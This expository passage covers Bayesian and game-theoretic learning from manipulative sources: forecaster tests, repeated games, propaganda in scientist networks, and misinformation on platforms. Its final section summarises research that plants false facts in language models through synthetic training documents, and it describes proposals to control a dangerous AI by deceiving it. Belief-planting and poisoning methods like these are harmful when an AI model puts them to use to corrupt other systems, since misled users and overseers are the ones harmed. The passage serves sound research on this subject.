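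The minimax argument fails here at its second step. If Nature tosses a coin to decide whether the chance is 20% or 80%, no single chance describes the result, so the outlet can't present that coin toss as its theory. But Ruth will reject a true expert if her assumption about how drugs behave is wrong.

The learner can also *ask for a complete theory in advance* and keep collecting data indefinitely. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg proposed tests of this kind in 2006. The forecaster must state the probability of every possible course that an endless series of results might take. His theory then passes only if the actual series falls in a set that the test specifies for that theory. This set must have probability one under the theory, but it is small in a topological sense. For example, the theory that every drug has an independent 50% chance of working might pass only if the share of drugs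 that work settles at 50%. In this topological sense, the typical endless series never settles at any share.

Dekel and Feinberg showed that under some such test, whatever lottery a pretender uses, he is certain to fail on some series of results. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that is unlikely to reject a true expert and that pretenders can't be sure of passing. But this kind of test has to use predictions about what would follow results that haven't occurred yet, so Ruth can't apply it to an outlet that prints only a probability for the next drug. She may also have to wait longer than any limit she sets in advance, and the series on which the pretender fails may not be the one that occurs.

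Finally, the pretender may have *too little computing power*. The minimax theorem shows that a successful lottery exists, but not how to find it, and 100 drugs have 2^100 possible series of results. In 2009, Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra described a test that is quick to run, but that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving very hard computational problems. Factoring large numbers is a familiar example of a hard problem, since nobody has published a fast way to do it on ordinary computers. This protection depends on such problems being hard, and on the source having no more computing power than the learner supposes. It doesn't extend to calibration tests, because the outlet needed only a few sums per drug to fake calibration.

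### Predicting an opponent

So far, drugs have worked or failed regardless of what Ruth believed. Predicting what the outlet will do is harder, because the outlet can react to her predictions.

Suppose the outlet makes one claim a week, and Ruth either believes it or assumes the opposite. She wins if she ends up right, and the outlet wins if she ends up wrong. Game theorists call this *matching pennies*, after a game in which two players each lay down a coin. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ.

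Suppose Ruth believes the outlet's first claim, and believes each later claim if at least half of the earlier ones were true. If the outlet knows this rule, it lies in the first week. Ruth will reject the second claim because the first was false, so the outlet tells the truth. Half of its claims have now been true, so she believes the third, which is a lie. The outlet keeps alternating between lies and truths, and Ruth is wrong every week.

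A more elaborate rule would not help the learner. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) points out that for every rule for predicting an opponent's next move, there is an opponent who does the opposite of what it predicts. If the rule gives a lie a probability of at most one half, the opponent lies, and otherwise it tells the truth. The prediction is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points every time, even if the rule comes from Bayes' theorem.

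The outlet must be able to compute Ruth's prediction before it prints the claim, so whichever side can run the other's reasoning has an advantage. If Ruth tries to run the outlet's program, that program runs hers, hers runs the outlet's again, and neither finishes. She can protect herself by choosing at random, as Hedge does, but she will then be right half the time, which is no better than if she never read the outlet.

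### A grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that two Bayesians can learn to predict each other in a game they repeat forever. Each must start with a *grain of truth*, a prior that gives positive probability to the strategy the other player uses. Each must also play a best response to her beliefs. Play then comes close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player could do better by changing only her own strategy. In matching pennies, both players eventually choose more or less at random. Ruth would learn that the outlet's claims are worthless, and the outlet could no longer make her wrong more than half the time.

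It is hard to give both players such a prior. Each player's best strategy depends on what she thinks the other might do, so the strategies each considers possible must include the other's best response to beliefs of the same kind. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set that meets this condition. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The set contains every strategy of cooperating until a certain round, or until the other player cheats, and cheating from then on. A player who expects one of these strategies has a best response that is also in the set. If the set also includes copying the other player's last move, this is no longer true.

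Nachbar shows that the difficulty is general. Suppose both players consider a broad set of fairly simple strategies, without favouring those that happen to suit each other. Nachbar proves that in many games, matching pennies among them, they can't have both of the following:

- Each player learns to predict the other whenever both use strategies from the set.
- Each player has a best response in the set.

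Suppose Ruth has a deterministic strategy from the set. The set is broad, so it contains a strategy for the outlet that defeats hers every week. If she could learn to predict that strategy, she would see that she was losing and do something else. Her original strategy can therefore be a best response only if she was sure that the outlet would not defeat her in this way. Nachbar concludes that optimising players with such beliefs will each choose a strategy that the other was certain they would not use.

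Suppose, for example, that each player thinks the other makes a fresh random choice every week with fixed but unknown odds. Ruth should then keep a record of the outlet's lies and respond to the odds she infers. But the outlet will be keeping a record too, and a player who responds to a record isn't choosing with fixed odds, so each player's assumption about the other is too simple.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar asks for too much, because a player needs to be able to learn only the strategies that an optimising opponent would use, not every strategy in the set. In many games where the players gain by coordinating, a strategy that defeats Ruth also harms the opponent who uses it, so she can ignore it. Norman shows that Bayesian learning can succeed in many games of this kind, but not in matching pennies, where the outlet gains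 exactly when Ruth loses. His reply therefore helps a learner whose source shares enough of her aims, but not one whose source has directly opposed interests.

### Strategies that can refer to themselves

Leike and colleagues found a much larger set of strategies with a grain of truth. They use a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do. A player can ask it whether a program will output 1 with a probability above, say, one half. The program can also consult the oracle, even about itself.

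An oracle that answers questions about programs that consult it can avoid contradicting itself by sometimes answering at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the other number. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle chooses its answer by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. Neither output is then more likely, so there is no contradiction.

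The set contains every strategy that a program can carry out using the oracle and random numbers. This includes all computable strategies and the best responses of Bayesians who are uncertain which strategy in the set they face. When two moves are equally good, the oracle can randomise between them. Both players in matching pennies can therefore end up randomising, although each is only trying to make the best move.

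Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that if the set contains a random strategy, it also contains a deterministic one that always makes a move the random one might have made, and the oracle's set doesn't meet this condition. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2016 paper did not fully prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplies the proof.

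Dean Foster and Peyton Young object that if payoffs vary by tiny random amounts, two moves are almost never exactly equal in value, so an optimising player won't randomise. Her opponent can then exploit her if he learns to predict her. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework doesn't allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can affect the players' beliefs enough to make two moves exactly equal.

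The solution relies on strong assumptions, starting with a reflective oracle, whose answers no program can compute. A program can at best approximate some of these oracles in the limit, by making a series of guesses that eventually come as close as one likes to the right answers. Nobody running the program can tell when the current guess is close enough. All the players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it "hard to see" how to justify, although they suggest it might suit members of a common culture. A manipulator has no obvious reason to use the same oracle as Ruth.

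A grain of truth may also not be enough if the players don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesians play matching pennies without knowing the rules. One plays heads, heads, tails over and over, and the other always plays heads and loses two rounds in three. The loser could win every round by adapting to this pattern, but under her prior, any change would almost certainly leave her with nothing forever. She therefore never tries one, and never gets the evidence that would correct this belief.

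The players can avoid such traps by *Thompson sampling*. From time to time, a player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by their current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players do this with suitable priors, each player's strategy becomes nearly the best response to the others', even in an unknown game. The drawback is that a player will sometimes act on a hypothesis she considers unlikely. Ruth, for example, might take a drug that she thought would probably destroy her liver.

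### When the learner never considered the right hypothesis

If Ruth's prior excludes the outlet's actual rule, she may still become certain of a hypothesis. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, under suitable conditions, her beliefs will concentrate on whichever of her hypotheses is closest to the truth. Closeness here is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also sets the speed of learning.

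Suppose Ruth thinks that an outlet is either honest and right 80% of the time, or useless and right 50% of the time, regardless of whose drug it writes about. The outlet is actually right 90% of the time about other companies' drugs but only 20% of the time about the manufacturer's, which make up a fifth of the total, so it is right 76% of the time overall. The divergence from the truth is 0.005 for the honest hypothesis and 0.142 for the useless one, so each report she checks multiplies the odds of honesty by about 1.15 on average. After 100 reports, the odds will typically have grown by a factor of about 900,000. Ruth will be almost certain that the outlet is right 80% of the time about the manufacturer's drugs, although the true figure is 20%.

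Ruth's own probabilities give her no reason to look for the mistake. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian gives probability zero to the set of futures in which her forecasts are not calibrated, as Foster and Vohra explain in a paper on games. So before she starts, Ruth is certain that she will be calibrated in the long run, whatever her prior leaves out.

She can find the mistake if she checks how well the hypotheses in her prior fit the data. If she looks up ten of the manufacturer's drugs and finds that the outlet was right about only two, neither hypothesis fits well. If the outlet were honest, the probability of a result this bad would be about one in 13,000. But she has to think of sorting the reports by manufacturer. If she tried 1,000 unrelated ways of choosing ten reports from an honest outlet, she would have up to an 8% chance of finding a result this bad by luck. A manipulator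 who knew which groups of reports she would check could also confine its lies to a group she never looked at.

Berk's theorem assumes that the data don't depend on what Ruth believes, but the outlet that alternated between lies and truths reacted to her. If she had considered only fixed rates of lying, she would have settled on 50%. That rate fits the overall record perfectly, though a reader who noticed the pattern could have predicted whether each claim was true. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo developed a theory of such situations in 2016. In their equilibrium, each player does what seems best given whichever of the beliefs she considers fit the evidence best, even if none of them is true.

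### Why not consider everything?

Ruth could try to avoid this problem by giving some probability to every rule the outlet might follow. Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that this is impossible for any reasoner with limited computing power. To correct for filtering, a listener must consider why the speaker chose to say something, as the buyer did with the clever arguer. Demski shows that working this out can be too hard even if the speaker follows a rule so simple that the listener can predict the speaker's next statement.

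He makes three assumptions about the listener:

- She gives some probability to the speaker listing any set of statements that a program could list.
- She thinks that the speaker may choose what to say but never says anything false.
- Her probabilities for a statement and its negation never add up to more than one.

The problem arises if the speaker lists the theorems of arithmetic one by one. A simple program can do this by checking every possible proof in turn.

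1. The listener gives this program some probability from the start. As its predictions keep coming true, its probability eventually rises above 50%.
2. Consider a theorem that the speaker has not yet stated. The listener now gives more than a 50% chance that the speaker will state it one day.
3. She thinks that the speaker says only true things, so she must already give the theorem itself a probability above 50%.
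4. By the same reasoning, if arithmetic refutes a statement, she must give its negation more than 50% and the statement less than 50%.
5. Anyone who could calculate her probabilities could therefore tell the provable statements from the refutable ones. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for all statements, so no program can calculate her probabilities.

The listener can't avoid this problem by trusting the speaker a little less. If she gives each of its claims only a 90% chance of being true and becomes 60% sure that the speaker is listing theorems, she must still give every theorem a probability of at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. The rest of the argument then follows.

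The argument requires the listener to already know everything that follows from her hypothesis about the speaker. No limited reasoner can do that for every hypothesis, even when no one is selecting evidence, so one could object that filtering is not the real problem. But the standard Bayesian theory does require this knowledge. It treats whatever a hypothesis implies as certain given that hypothesis, and cannot represent an implication that the listener has not yet worked out.

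Another reply is to drop the third assumption. *Logical induction*, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. These probabilities may be inconsistent with one another at any given time and become fully consistent only in the limit. The method is computable but far too slow for practical use, and a listener may have to act while her probabilities are still inconsistent.

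Ruth's problem is much smaller than all of arithmetic, so Demski's result doesn't prevent her from doing the exact calculation for a short list of rules, as she did with the unreported trials. But a manufacturer that knows her list can still choose a rule that isn't on it.

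## Can propaganda mislead a whole community of honest inquirers?

Ruth can't run drug trials, so she depends on scientists who can. Because scientists share their results and correct each other's mistakes, a community of them might be harder to mislead than a single reader. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published a model of such a community in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later applied it to science.

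Suppose twenty neurologists can treat migraine with an old drug, which they know helps 50% of patients, or with a new one. The new drug helps 55%, but the neurologists know only that the figure is either 55% or 45%. Each starts by assigning a random probability to the new drug being better. Every round has three steps.

1. Neurologists who think the new drug is probably better give it to ten patients each. The others use the old drug and learn nothing about the new one.
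2. Each neurologist shares her results with her neighbours in the network. In a *complete* network everyone is her neighbour, while in a *cycle* she has only two.
3. They all update by Bayes' rule on the results they have seen.

The process stops when all the scientists are more than 99% sure that the new drug is better, or when all of them have gone back to the old one. In the second case nobody tests the new drug any more, so an honest community can settle on the worse treatment through bad luck alone. Zollman found that scientists who share less can do better, because an unlucky run of results then doesn't discourage everyone at once.

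Each patient helped by the new drug multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, and each patient not helped divides them by the same amount. The change in the odds therefore depends only on the number of patients helped minus the number not helped. In a study of ten patients, this difference is +1 on average.

### Misleading officials with real results

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) adds two kinds of participant to this model. Officials do no research but listen to some of the scientists, and they start out preferring the old treatment. A propagandist wants them to keep preferring it.

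The propagandist copies methods that the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway found in the records of the American tobacco industry. In December 1953, the heads of the tobacco companies agreed to respond to research on smoking and cancer with their own studies. The next year, their research committee sent a pamphlet that emphasised favourable findings to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers.

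Weatherall and colleagues model two of these methods. In *selective sharing*, the propagandist passes on independent scientists' results that happen to favour the old treatment. In *biased production*, he runs his own studies and publishes only the ones that favour it. He doesn't falsify anything or use worse methods than the scientists do.

By chance, the new drug will help fewer than five patients in about 26% of ten-patient studies, so if all twenty neurologists are testing it, the propagandist can send the officials about five unfavourable studies every round. In simulations with these figures and a cycle network, the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth while the officials became convinced of the opposite. Without the propagandist, the officials' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'. Weatherall and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and excluded the runs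 in which the scientists failed to reach the truth, which made up at most 10%.

In this model, the scientists and the propagandist pull an official's beliefs in opposite directions. Each study she hears about directly from a scientist adds 1 to her balance on average. Unfavourable studies make up 26% of the total and have an average balance of about −3, so by sharing them the propagandist subtracts about 0.79 for every study anyone runs. With twenty studies a round, that comes to almost 16, so she has to listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists before her beliefs tend towards the truth. If she notices when the propagandist sends her a study she has already counted, nine scientists are enough.

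The number also depends on the size of the studies and on how much better the new drug is.

| New drug helps | Patients per study | Studies that favour the old drug | Scientists an official must hear, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 26% | 16 |
| 60% | 10 | 17% | 5 |
| 55% | 100 | 13% | 2 |

Adding scientists doesn't help an official who still listens to the same number of them. With forty neurologists, the propagandist would have twice as many unfavourable studies to pass on, and the official would need to hear from 32 of them. A long scientific debate also gives the propagandist more time when he is winning. Sparse communication among scientists can therefore help them find the truth while making the public's beliefs less accurate.

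These officials take every study at face value. If they knew the propagandist sent them only unfavourable results, they could correct for it, as Ruth did with the unreported trials. But they may not recognise him, since some of the most effective propagandists have been respected scientists. The simulations can't show that selective sharing delayed action on smoking, although the historical records make that more plausible.

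### Why small studies help the propagandist

A propagandist who runs his own studies should make them as small as he can get away with. Suppose ten neurologists each treat ten patients a round and the officials hear from all of them, so the officials' balance rises by 10. The propagandist can afford to test 50 patients.

- If he runs one study of 50 patients, it will favour the old drug only about 20% of the time. On average he lowers the balance by 1.
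- If he runs five studies of ten patients, he lowers it by 4.
- If he runs fifty studies of one patient each, he can publish every failure and hide every success. He then lowers it by 22.5, and the officials move away from the truth.

Simulations by Weatherall and colleagues showed the same pattern. Selective sharing often works better for the propagandist, because other people pay for the studies and nobody can dismiss them as industry research. Selective sharing works best when studies are small, too. Weatherall and colleagues therefore recommend that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or that scientists combine their small studies before publishing.

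Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to cover controversial issues in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving each side roughly equal time. Suppose a journalist reports one study for each drug every round. With ten patients per study, the favourable one has an average balance of about +3.5 and the unfavourable one about −3, so together they add only 0.5, compared with 2 for two studies picked at random. In the simulations, balanced reporting never improved the officials' beliefs and often considerably slowed their progress towards the truth, but it didn't stop it.

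### When the biased source is a colleague

So far the propagandist has not influenced the scientists. In *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (2015), Holman and Bruner add a propagandist to the scientific community. His results are biased towards the worse treatment, and no evidence changes what he does. They found that he can prevent the community from ever converging on the truth.

One proposed remedy is to let scientists choose whom to trust. If they stop listening to colleagues whose results look too improbable, the biased scientist can lose his audience. This works better with large studies. Suppose he reports that the new drug helps 40% of patients. Four successes in ten would not look improbable. But 400 in 1,000 is 50 fewer than even the drug's critics expect, a gap of more than three standard deviations. He could avoid this by reporting 45%, the rate the critics expect.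 They would then trust him more than their honest colleagues, because they judge results by their own beliefs.

Industry can also adapt by funding honest scientists. Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by industrial selection* (2017) argues that this can bias a community without corrupting anyone in it. Scientists study the same question with different methods, and some methods tend to give results that a company likes. The company only has to fund the scientists who already use those methods.

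Weatherall and colleagues describe how this happened with a class of heart drugs. Studies that measured whether the drugs prevented irregular heartbeats found them very successful, but later studies that counted deaths found that the drugs killed patients. Industry had paid for only the first kind of study. Tobacco companies similarly supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research showed that asbestos causes lung cancer, because his work drew attention away from cigarettes.

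Suppose half of all laboratories measure heartbeats and half count deaths, and industry money lets the first half publish twice as much as the second. If universities give jobs in proportion to publications, and young scientists keep the methods they learned, two thirds of the next generation will measure heartbeats. If the money continues, the share will rise to four fifths in the following generation and eight ninths in the one after. Learning whom to trust helps little, because every laboratory reports its results honestly. Independent funding can make the problem worse if it goes to the scientists with the most publications, because industry money has already helped its preferred scientists publish more.

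Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019), in *Influence and seepage*, reached a milder conclusion about stubborn scientists. They simulated a community of Bayesian scientists who learned from the historical evidence on climate change and talked to one another. When they added a minority who resisted the evidence, the other scientists still recognized that the climate was changing, but took longer to agree. The public heard from both groups and remained undecided.

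One likely reason for the difference is that new temperature records arrive whatever anyone believes. In the drug model, scientists stop producing evidence about the new drug once they lose faith in it, and only the biased colleague keeps reporting. A steady supply of evidence can thus protect the scientists, but in both the tobacco and climate models it doesn't protect a public that relies on what others tell it.

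### Attacks on trust

A propagandist can also try to make people distrust the scientists. In 2020, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguished two ways a group can become isolated from outside opinion. In an *epistemic bubble*, people don't hear opposing views, perhaps only because their friends all read the same things. In an *echo chamber*, people may hear opposing views often but have learned to distrust anyone who holds them.

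Nguyen argues that a bubble bursts when its members meet the missing evidence, but that the same evidence can strengthen an echo chamber. A member of an echo chamber has to start trusting outsiders before the outsiders' arguments can have any effect. His example is Derek Black, who grew up as a leading young white nationalist and began to change his mind after a Jewish fellow student invited him to Sabbath dinners.

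The philosopher Endre Begby uses the term *evidential pre-emption* for a technique that produces this distrust. The speaker makes a claim and warns his audience that others will contradict it, suggesting that their objections will be misleading or that he has already taken them into account. When the objections arrive, the audience is ready to dismiss them.

Suppose a newsletter tells Ruth that a new drug works. She gives the newsletter a 50% chance of being reliable, in which case the drug certainly works. If the newsletter is unreliable, the drug has the usual one-third chance of working, so her probability that it works is two thirds. Neurologists then condemn the drug. Honest neurologists condemn 20% of drugs that work and 80% of those that fail, so their verdict has a likelihood ratio of 4 against the drug, and her probability that it works falls to one third. Her trust in the newsletter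 falls from 50% to 25%.

Now suppose the newsletter had also told her that a rival company was paying the neurologists to condemn everything this manufacturer makes. If the newsletter is reliable, the neurologists were certain to condemn the drug. If it is unreliable and they are honest, there was a 60% chance they would. Their verdict now raises her trust in the newsletter from 50% to 62.5%, because the newsletter predicted it, and her probability that the drug works stays at two thirds. Without the newsletter's warning, the same verdict would have halved that probability.

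Ruth has followed Bayes' rule, and the warning might have been true. Doctors give patients similar warnings about people who sell miracle cures. But she can test the newsletter's account. It was safe to predict that the neurologists would object, because they probably would have done so anyway. But if they condemn everything the manufacturer makes, they must also have condemned its earlier drugs, including the good ones. If Ruth finds that they praised one of these, and the regulator confirmed that it works, she can reject the newsletter's account. Her probability that the new drug works then drops to 11%.

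The newsletter could reply that the rival has bribed the regulator too. This should make the newsletter somewhat less credible, since a story that requires two conspiracies is less probable than one that requires only the first. But a reader who accepts each new excuse without lowering her confidence in the whole story will never have to give it up.

### A source with an answer to everything

In *When learning becomes impossible*, Asher and Hunter (2022) study readers in this position. A reader uses her trust in a source to decide how much of its news to believe, then uses that news to decide how much to trust the source. Asher and Hunter call the result *interpretive blindness*.

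In Asher and Hunter's example, a reader has two hypotheses about a source. One gives each instalment of its news a probability of 80%, and the other gives it 20%. She starts with 60% confidence in the first. Each instalment multiplies the odds in its favour by 4, so her confidence rises to 86%, then 96%, then 99%, although she has checked nothing. Asher and Hunter say that the instalments can even repeat old content. Repetition would not raise a more careful Bayesian's confidence, because an unreliable outlet repeats itself as readily as a reliable one. Their model therefore better describes a reader who mistakes familiarity for confirmation.

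The reader becomes blind if she also assumes that her source covers everything relevant. The more she trusts it, the less she believes anything it leaves out, until she gives no weight to evidence found only elsewhere. Asher and Hunter conclude that bubbles are harder to burst than Nguyen thinks, because contrary evidence may arrive after the reader has learned to ignore it.

A reader might protect herself with rules for judging sources, such as trusting those whose predictions come true, and with further rules for judging these rules. But some sources are what Asher and Hunter call *argumentatively complete*: they have a reply to every objection and to every rule that would discredit them. If a prediction fails, such a source says that someone sabotaged it, and if the people who track its predictions disagree, it says that they are biased. Asher and Hunter prove that such a source can defeat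 any finite number of levels of rules, as long as the reader keeps updating on what it tells her.

They also assume that she can learn about the subject only from what others say. Ruth isn't in that position with migraine pills, because she can feel whether she still has a headache, whatever a newsletter says. She is much closer to it with a drug's effect on death rates.

### When knowing about misinformation makes it worse

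A community can be stuck even if nobody has taught its members to distrust anyone in particular. *Learning in a Post-Truth World* (Mostagir and Siderius, 2021) compares two communities that read the same news. One consists of Bayesians who know that some of the news is false. The other consists of DeGroot learners, who take all the news at face value and then repeatedly average their opinions.

Suppose a drug fails, and the two communities read a very large number of forum posts about it. Three quarters of the posts are genuine, and 60% of those are right. Someone has planted the other quarter, regardless of whether the drug works. The Bayesians know all these figures, but they don't know what share of the planted posts praise the drug, and they consider every share equally likely. In fact 64% do, so 54% of all posts are unfavourable. The Bayesians can explain this in two ways:

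- The drug fails, and 64% of the planted posts praise it.
- The drug works, and only 4% of the planted posts praise it.

Both explanations predict exactly 54% and the Bayesians consider them equally likely, so the Bayesians all keep their original opinions. Those who favored the drug conclude that its opponents have flooded the forum with planted posts. The averagers don't consider that posts might be planted. They end up with an average probability of 49.5% that the drug works, which is just low enough for all of them to reject it.

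With these figures, at least one Bayesian will get the answer wrong whenever 60% or more of the planted posts are on the wrong side. The averagers get it wrong only when that share is above 80%. If every such share is equally likely, the Bayesian community fails 40% of the time and the averaging community 20%. Mostagir and Siderius prove that Bayesians do worse by this measure when misinformation exceeds a threshold, which in this example is one sixth of all posts. Below that threshold, correct genuine posts are always in the majority, and both communities learn the truth.

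However, Mostagir and Siderius count a community as failing if anyone in it is wrong. In this example, failure means that all of the averagers are wrong but only half of the Bayesians, assuming that the Bayesians' initial opinions were evenly divided. On average, 20% of people are wrong in either community. The follow-up paper, *When do Misinformation Policies (not) Work?*, reports that the main conclusions hold under other definitions of failure, including the expected share of people who are wrong, but on that measure the two communities in this example tie. The averagers' reliable advantage is that they end up agreeing, which matters most when people have to act together, as with vaccination.

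The follow-up paper also finds that policies against misinformation can affect the two communities differently. If a platform removes some false posts but doesn't reveal which, averagers learn better on the whole, while Bayesians learn worse because they can also disagree about what it removed. Showing people news from both sides helps averagers, but stops helping Bayesians once there is too much misinformation. Reminders to think about accuracy don't affect Bayesians, who already think about it. If much of the false news supports the truth, these reminders can even harm averagers, who may then reject the right conclusion along with the bad arguments for it.

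This more favourable view of balanced news doesn't contradict the result about balanced journalists. Limiting how far misinformation can lean to one side helps averagers, but giving equal space to genuine studies on each side hides that one side has more of them.

### Wrong stories that keep themselves popular

False beliefs can also last without a propagandist. *Learning from Viral Content* (Dasaratha and He, 2022) models a platform where users arrive one after another. Each user posts a new story, sees a sample of earlier stories and shares some of them. Users are Bayesians who know how the platform chooses stories, and they want to share only true ones. The *virality weight* is the probability that the platform fills a place in the feed based on how often users have shared each story, rather than at random.

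Suppose each new story is right 55% of the time, and each user sees ten stories and shares five. She can't tell which are right, so she shares stories that agree with the majority among the ten and her own. If the platform selects which stories to show purely by popularity, and the early stories happen to be mostly wrong, most users will see a wrong majority and share five wrong stories. Each user's own story will still be right 55% of the time. Her five shares and her own story each add one unit of popularity, and on average about 5.45 of these six units go to wrong stories. Wrong stories therefore keep about 91% of the total popularity, even though most stories on the platform are right.

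| Virality weight | How often the majority a user sees is right, in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 63% |
| 0.5 | about 90% |
| 1 (popularity only) | above 99% or below 1%, depending on early luck |

Giving popularity some weight helps, because a widely shared story carries information about the many stories that earlier users saw. Dasaratha and He prove that accuracy improves as the virality weight rises, up to a critical value. At that value, a second, misleading outcome becomes possible, and average accuracy suddenly drops. The critical value is lower when stories are less accurate, feeds are longer and users share more.

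Users in the misleading outcome are acting reasonably, because they can't tell which outcome they are in, and a majority is right more often than not across all the ways the platform might have developed. Dasaratha and He also find that the misleading outcome is still possible when a platform shows viral and ordinary stories in separate feeds, if users see enough viral stories. A better remedy is to choose stories mostly at random while a subject is new, and by popularity only after enough independent stories have accumulated.

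An outside observer may not be able to tell whether such a community agrees because its source is informative. *Learning About Informativeness* (Huang, 2024) considers investors who all use the same recommendation system, which may be useful or may produce only noise. Each investor sees earlier investors' choices and receives a private recommendation, while an observer sees only the choices. If a useless system often gives very strong recommendations, investors will keep breaking with the majority, and the observer will eventually learn that the system is useless. If its recommendations are mostly mild, investors will settle on one choice, just as they would with a useful system, and the observer may never find out whether the system is useful.

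## Do artificial learners come to distrust misleading sources?

Ruth could ask an AI system to read everything the five outlets have printed and compare it with the medical literature. This would help her only if the system was better than she is at recognising misleading sources. Most of the evidence on this comes from *language models*, programs that learn to predict the next word in a very large collection of text and are then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. When researchers say that a model believes a claim, they usually mean only that it answers and acts as if the claim were true.

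### Would a planted falsehood survive?

In *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, a page in the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it would be hard to keep a capable AI believing something false. They are replying to people who hope to control a dangerous system by deceiving it, for example by making it think it is in a simulation.

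Suppose developers train a system on texts in which only people who think the Earth is flat discuss its shape. An immature system might believe them. But the Earth's shape affects how distant ships look on the horizon and the length of shadows in different places, which Eratosthenes used to calculate the Earth's circumference more than 2,000 years ago. Three cities that are each a quarter of the way round the world from the other two form a triangle with three right angles, which is impossible on a flat surface. The developers can't hide all this evidence without crippling the system.

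Yudkowsky and Soares think that skill at prediction comes from general abilities, such as noticing surprises, proposing explanations and testing them. In their view, a system with these abilities would rediscover that the Earth is round, just as a scientist who had forgotten it would. A tiny irregularity in Mercury's orbit helped Einstein see that Newton's theory was wrong, and the mismatch between a flat-Earth theory and observations is much larger. They concede that a mind with one isolated false belief is possible in principle, but doubt that anyone could build a superintelligent one with today's methods.

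The argument assumes that the learner has evidence that can distinguish true claims from false ones. A flat Earth and a round one predict different observations almost everywhere, including different shadows, which no manipulator controls. Many false claims leave less evidence against them. Suppose the manufacturer reports that its drug prevented 30% of migraine attacks in a trial, when the real figure was 20%. Both figures are compatible with everything else known about the drug. A system that can't see the trial data or run another trial has almost no way to tell which is right, however intelligent it is. If hundreds of websites repeat the 30%, the false figure will also look well supported.

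How well current models handle a misleading source depends partly on how they encounter it. They may train on its text, read it in a *prompt* (the text a user or program gives a model to work on), or consult it repeatedly and receive feedback on how its advice turned out.

### Learning during training

A model in training usually can't keep a record of its sources as Ruth does. *The SMeL Test* (2025) notes that training text comes in no particular order and without source labels, so a model has to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. If a manufacturer imitated the style of a medical journal, the model would have trouble telling the two apart.

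A model that doesn't know the sources of statements might still favour true ones because they fit together better. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total probability it gave to that solution and every wrong one his program could have produced. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

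When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) gave the correct solutions 59% of the time. When the wrong solutions consistently followed a false rule, models of four sizes gave the correct ones between 43.5% and 48.8% of the time. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter, so these models had no real preference for truth or falsehood. In models with 0.4 to 3 billion parameters, the share of correct solutions fell from about 55% to 43% when the errors were made predictable from the problem.

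These models were tiny, and half of their data was wrong. The smaller ones didn't favour the truth even over random errors. One false rule of a different kind did lose to the truth, and Krestnikov can't explain why. But the main contrast, between random errors and consistent ones, is bad news for a learner with a manipulator among its sources, because anyone who plants falsehoods in training data or search results can make them consistent with each other.

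A model that already knows a lot should be harder to fool. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model. For each fact, they had an AI describe a world where the fact was true and write news articles, textbooks and papers from that world. They then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

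The models mostly came to believe the plausible falsehoods. A model that had learned that people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F used 450°F when it wrote software for an oven. Slocum and colleagues told models that their training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles, but this weakened the planted beliefs only slightly. The beliefs also persisted through four rounds of argument with another AI. In a second model, Qwen3-32B, they persisted even when the model reasoned for longer.

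Models held planted facts less firmly when the facts contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this false law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as the mistake when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. In measurements of the models' internal activity, plausible planted facts looked much like genuine knowledge, but the most implausible ones did not.

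Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore seems right about falsehoods like the flat Earth, but many others persisted in models that had plenty of true knowledge to compare them with. The results don't refute the argument, because neither model is close to the superintelligence it concerns. It is also hard to be sure what a model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model with a planted belief may be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts.

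### Learning which labels to trust

If training text carried labels, a model might learn which labels to rely on. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with made-up labels. The main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and had three steps.

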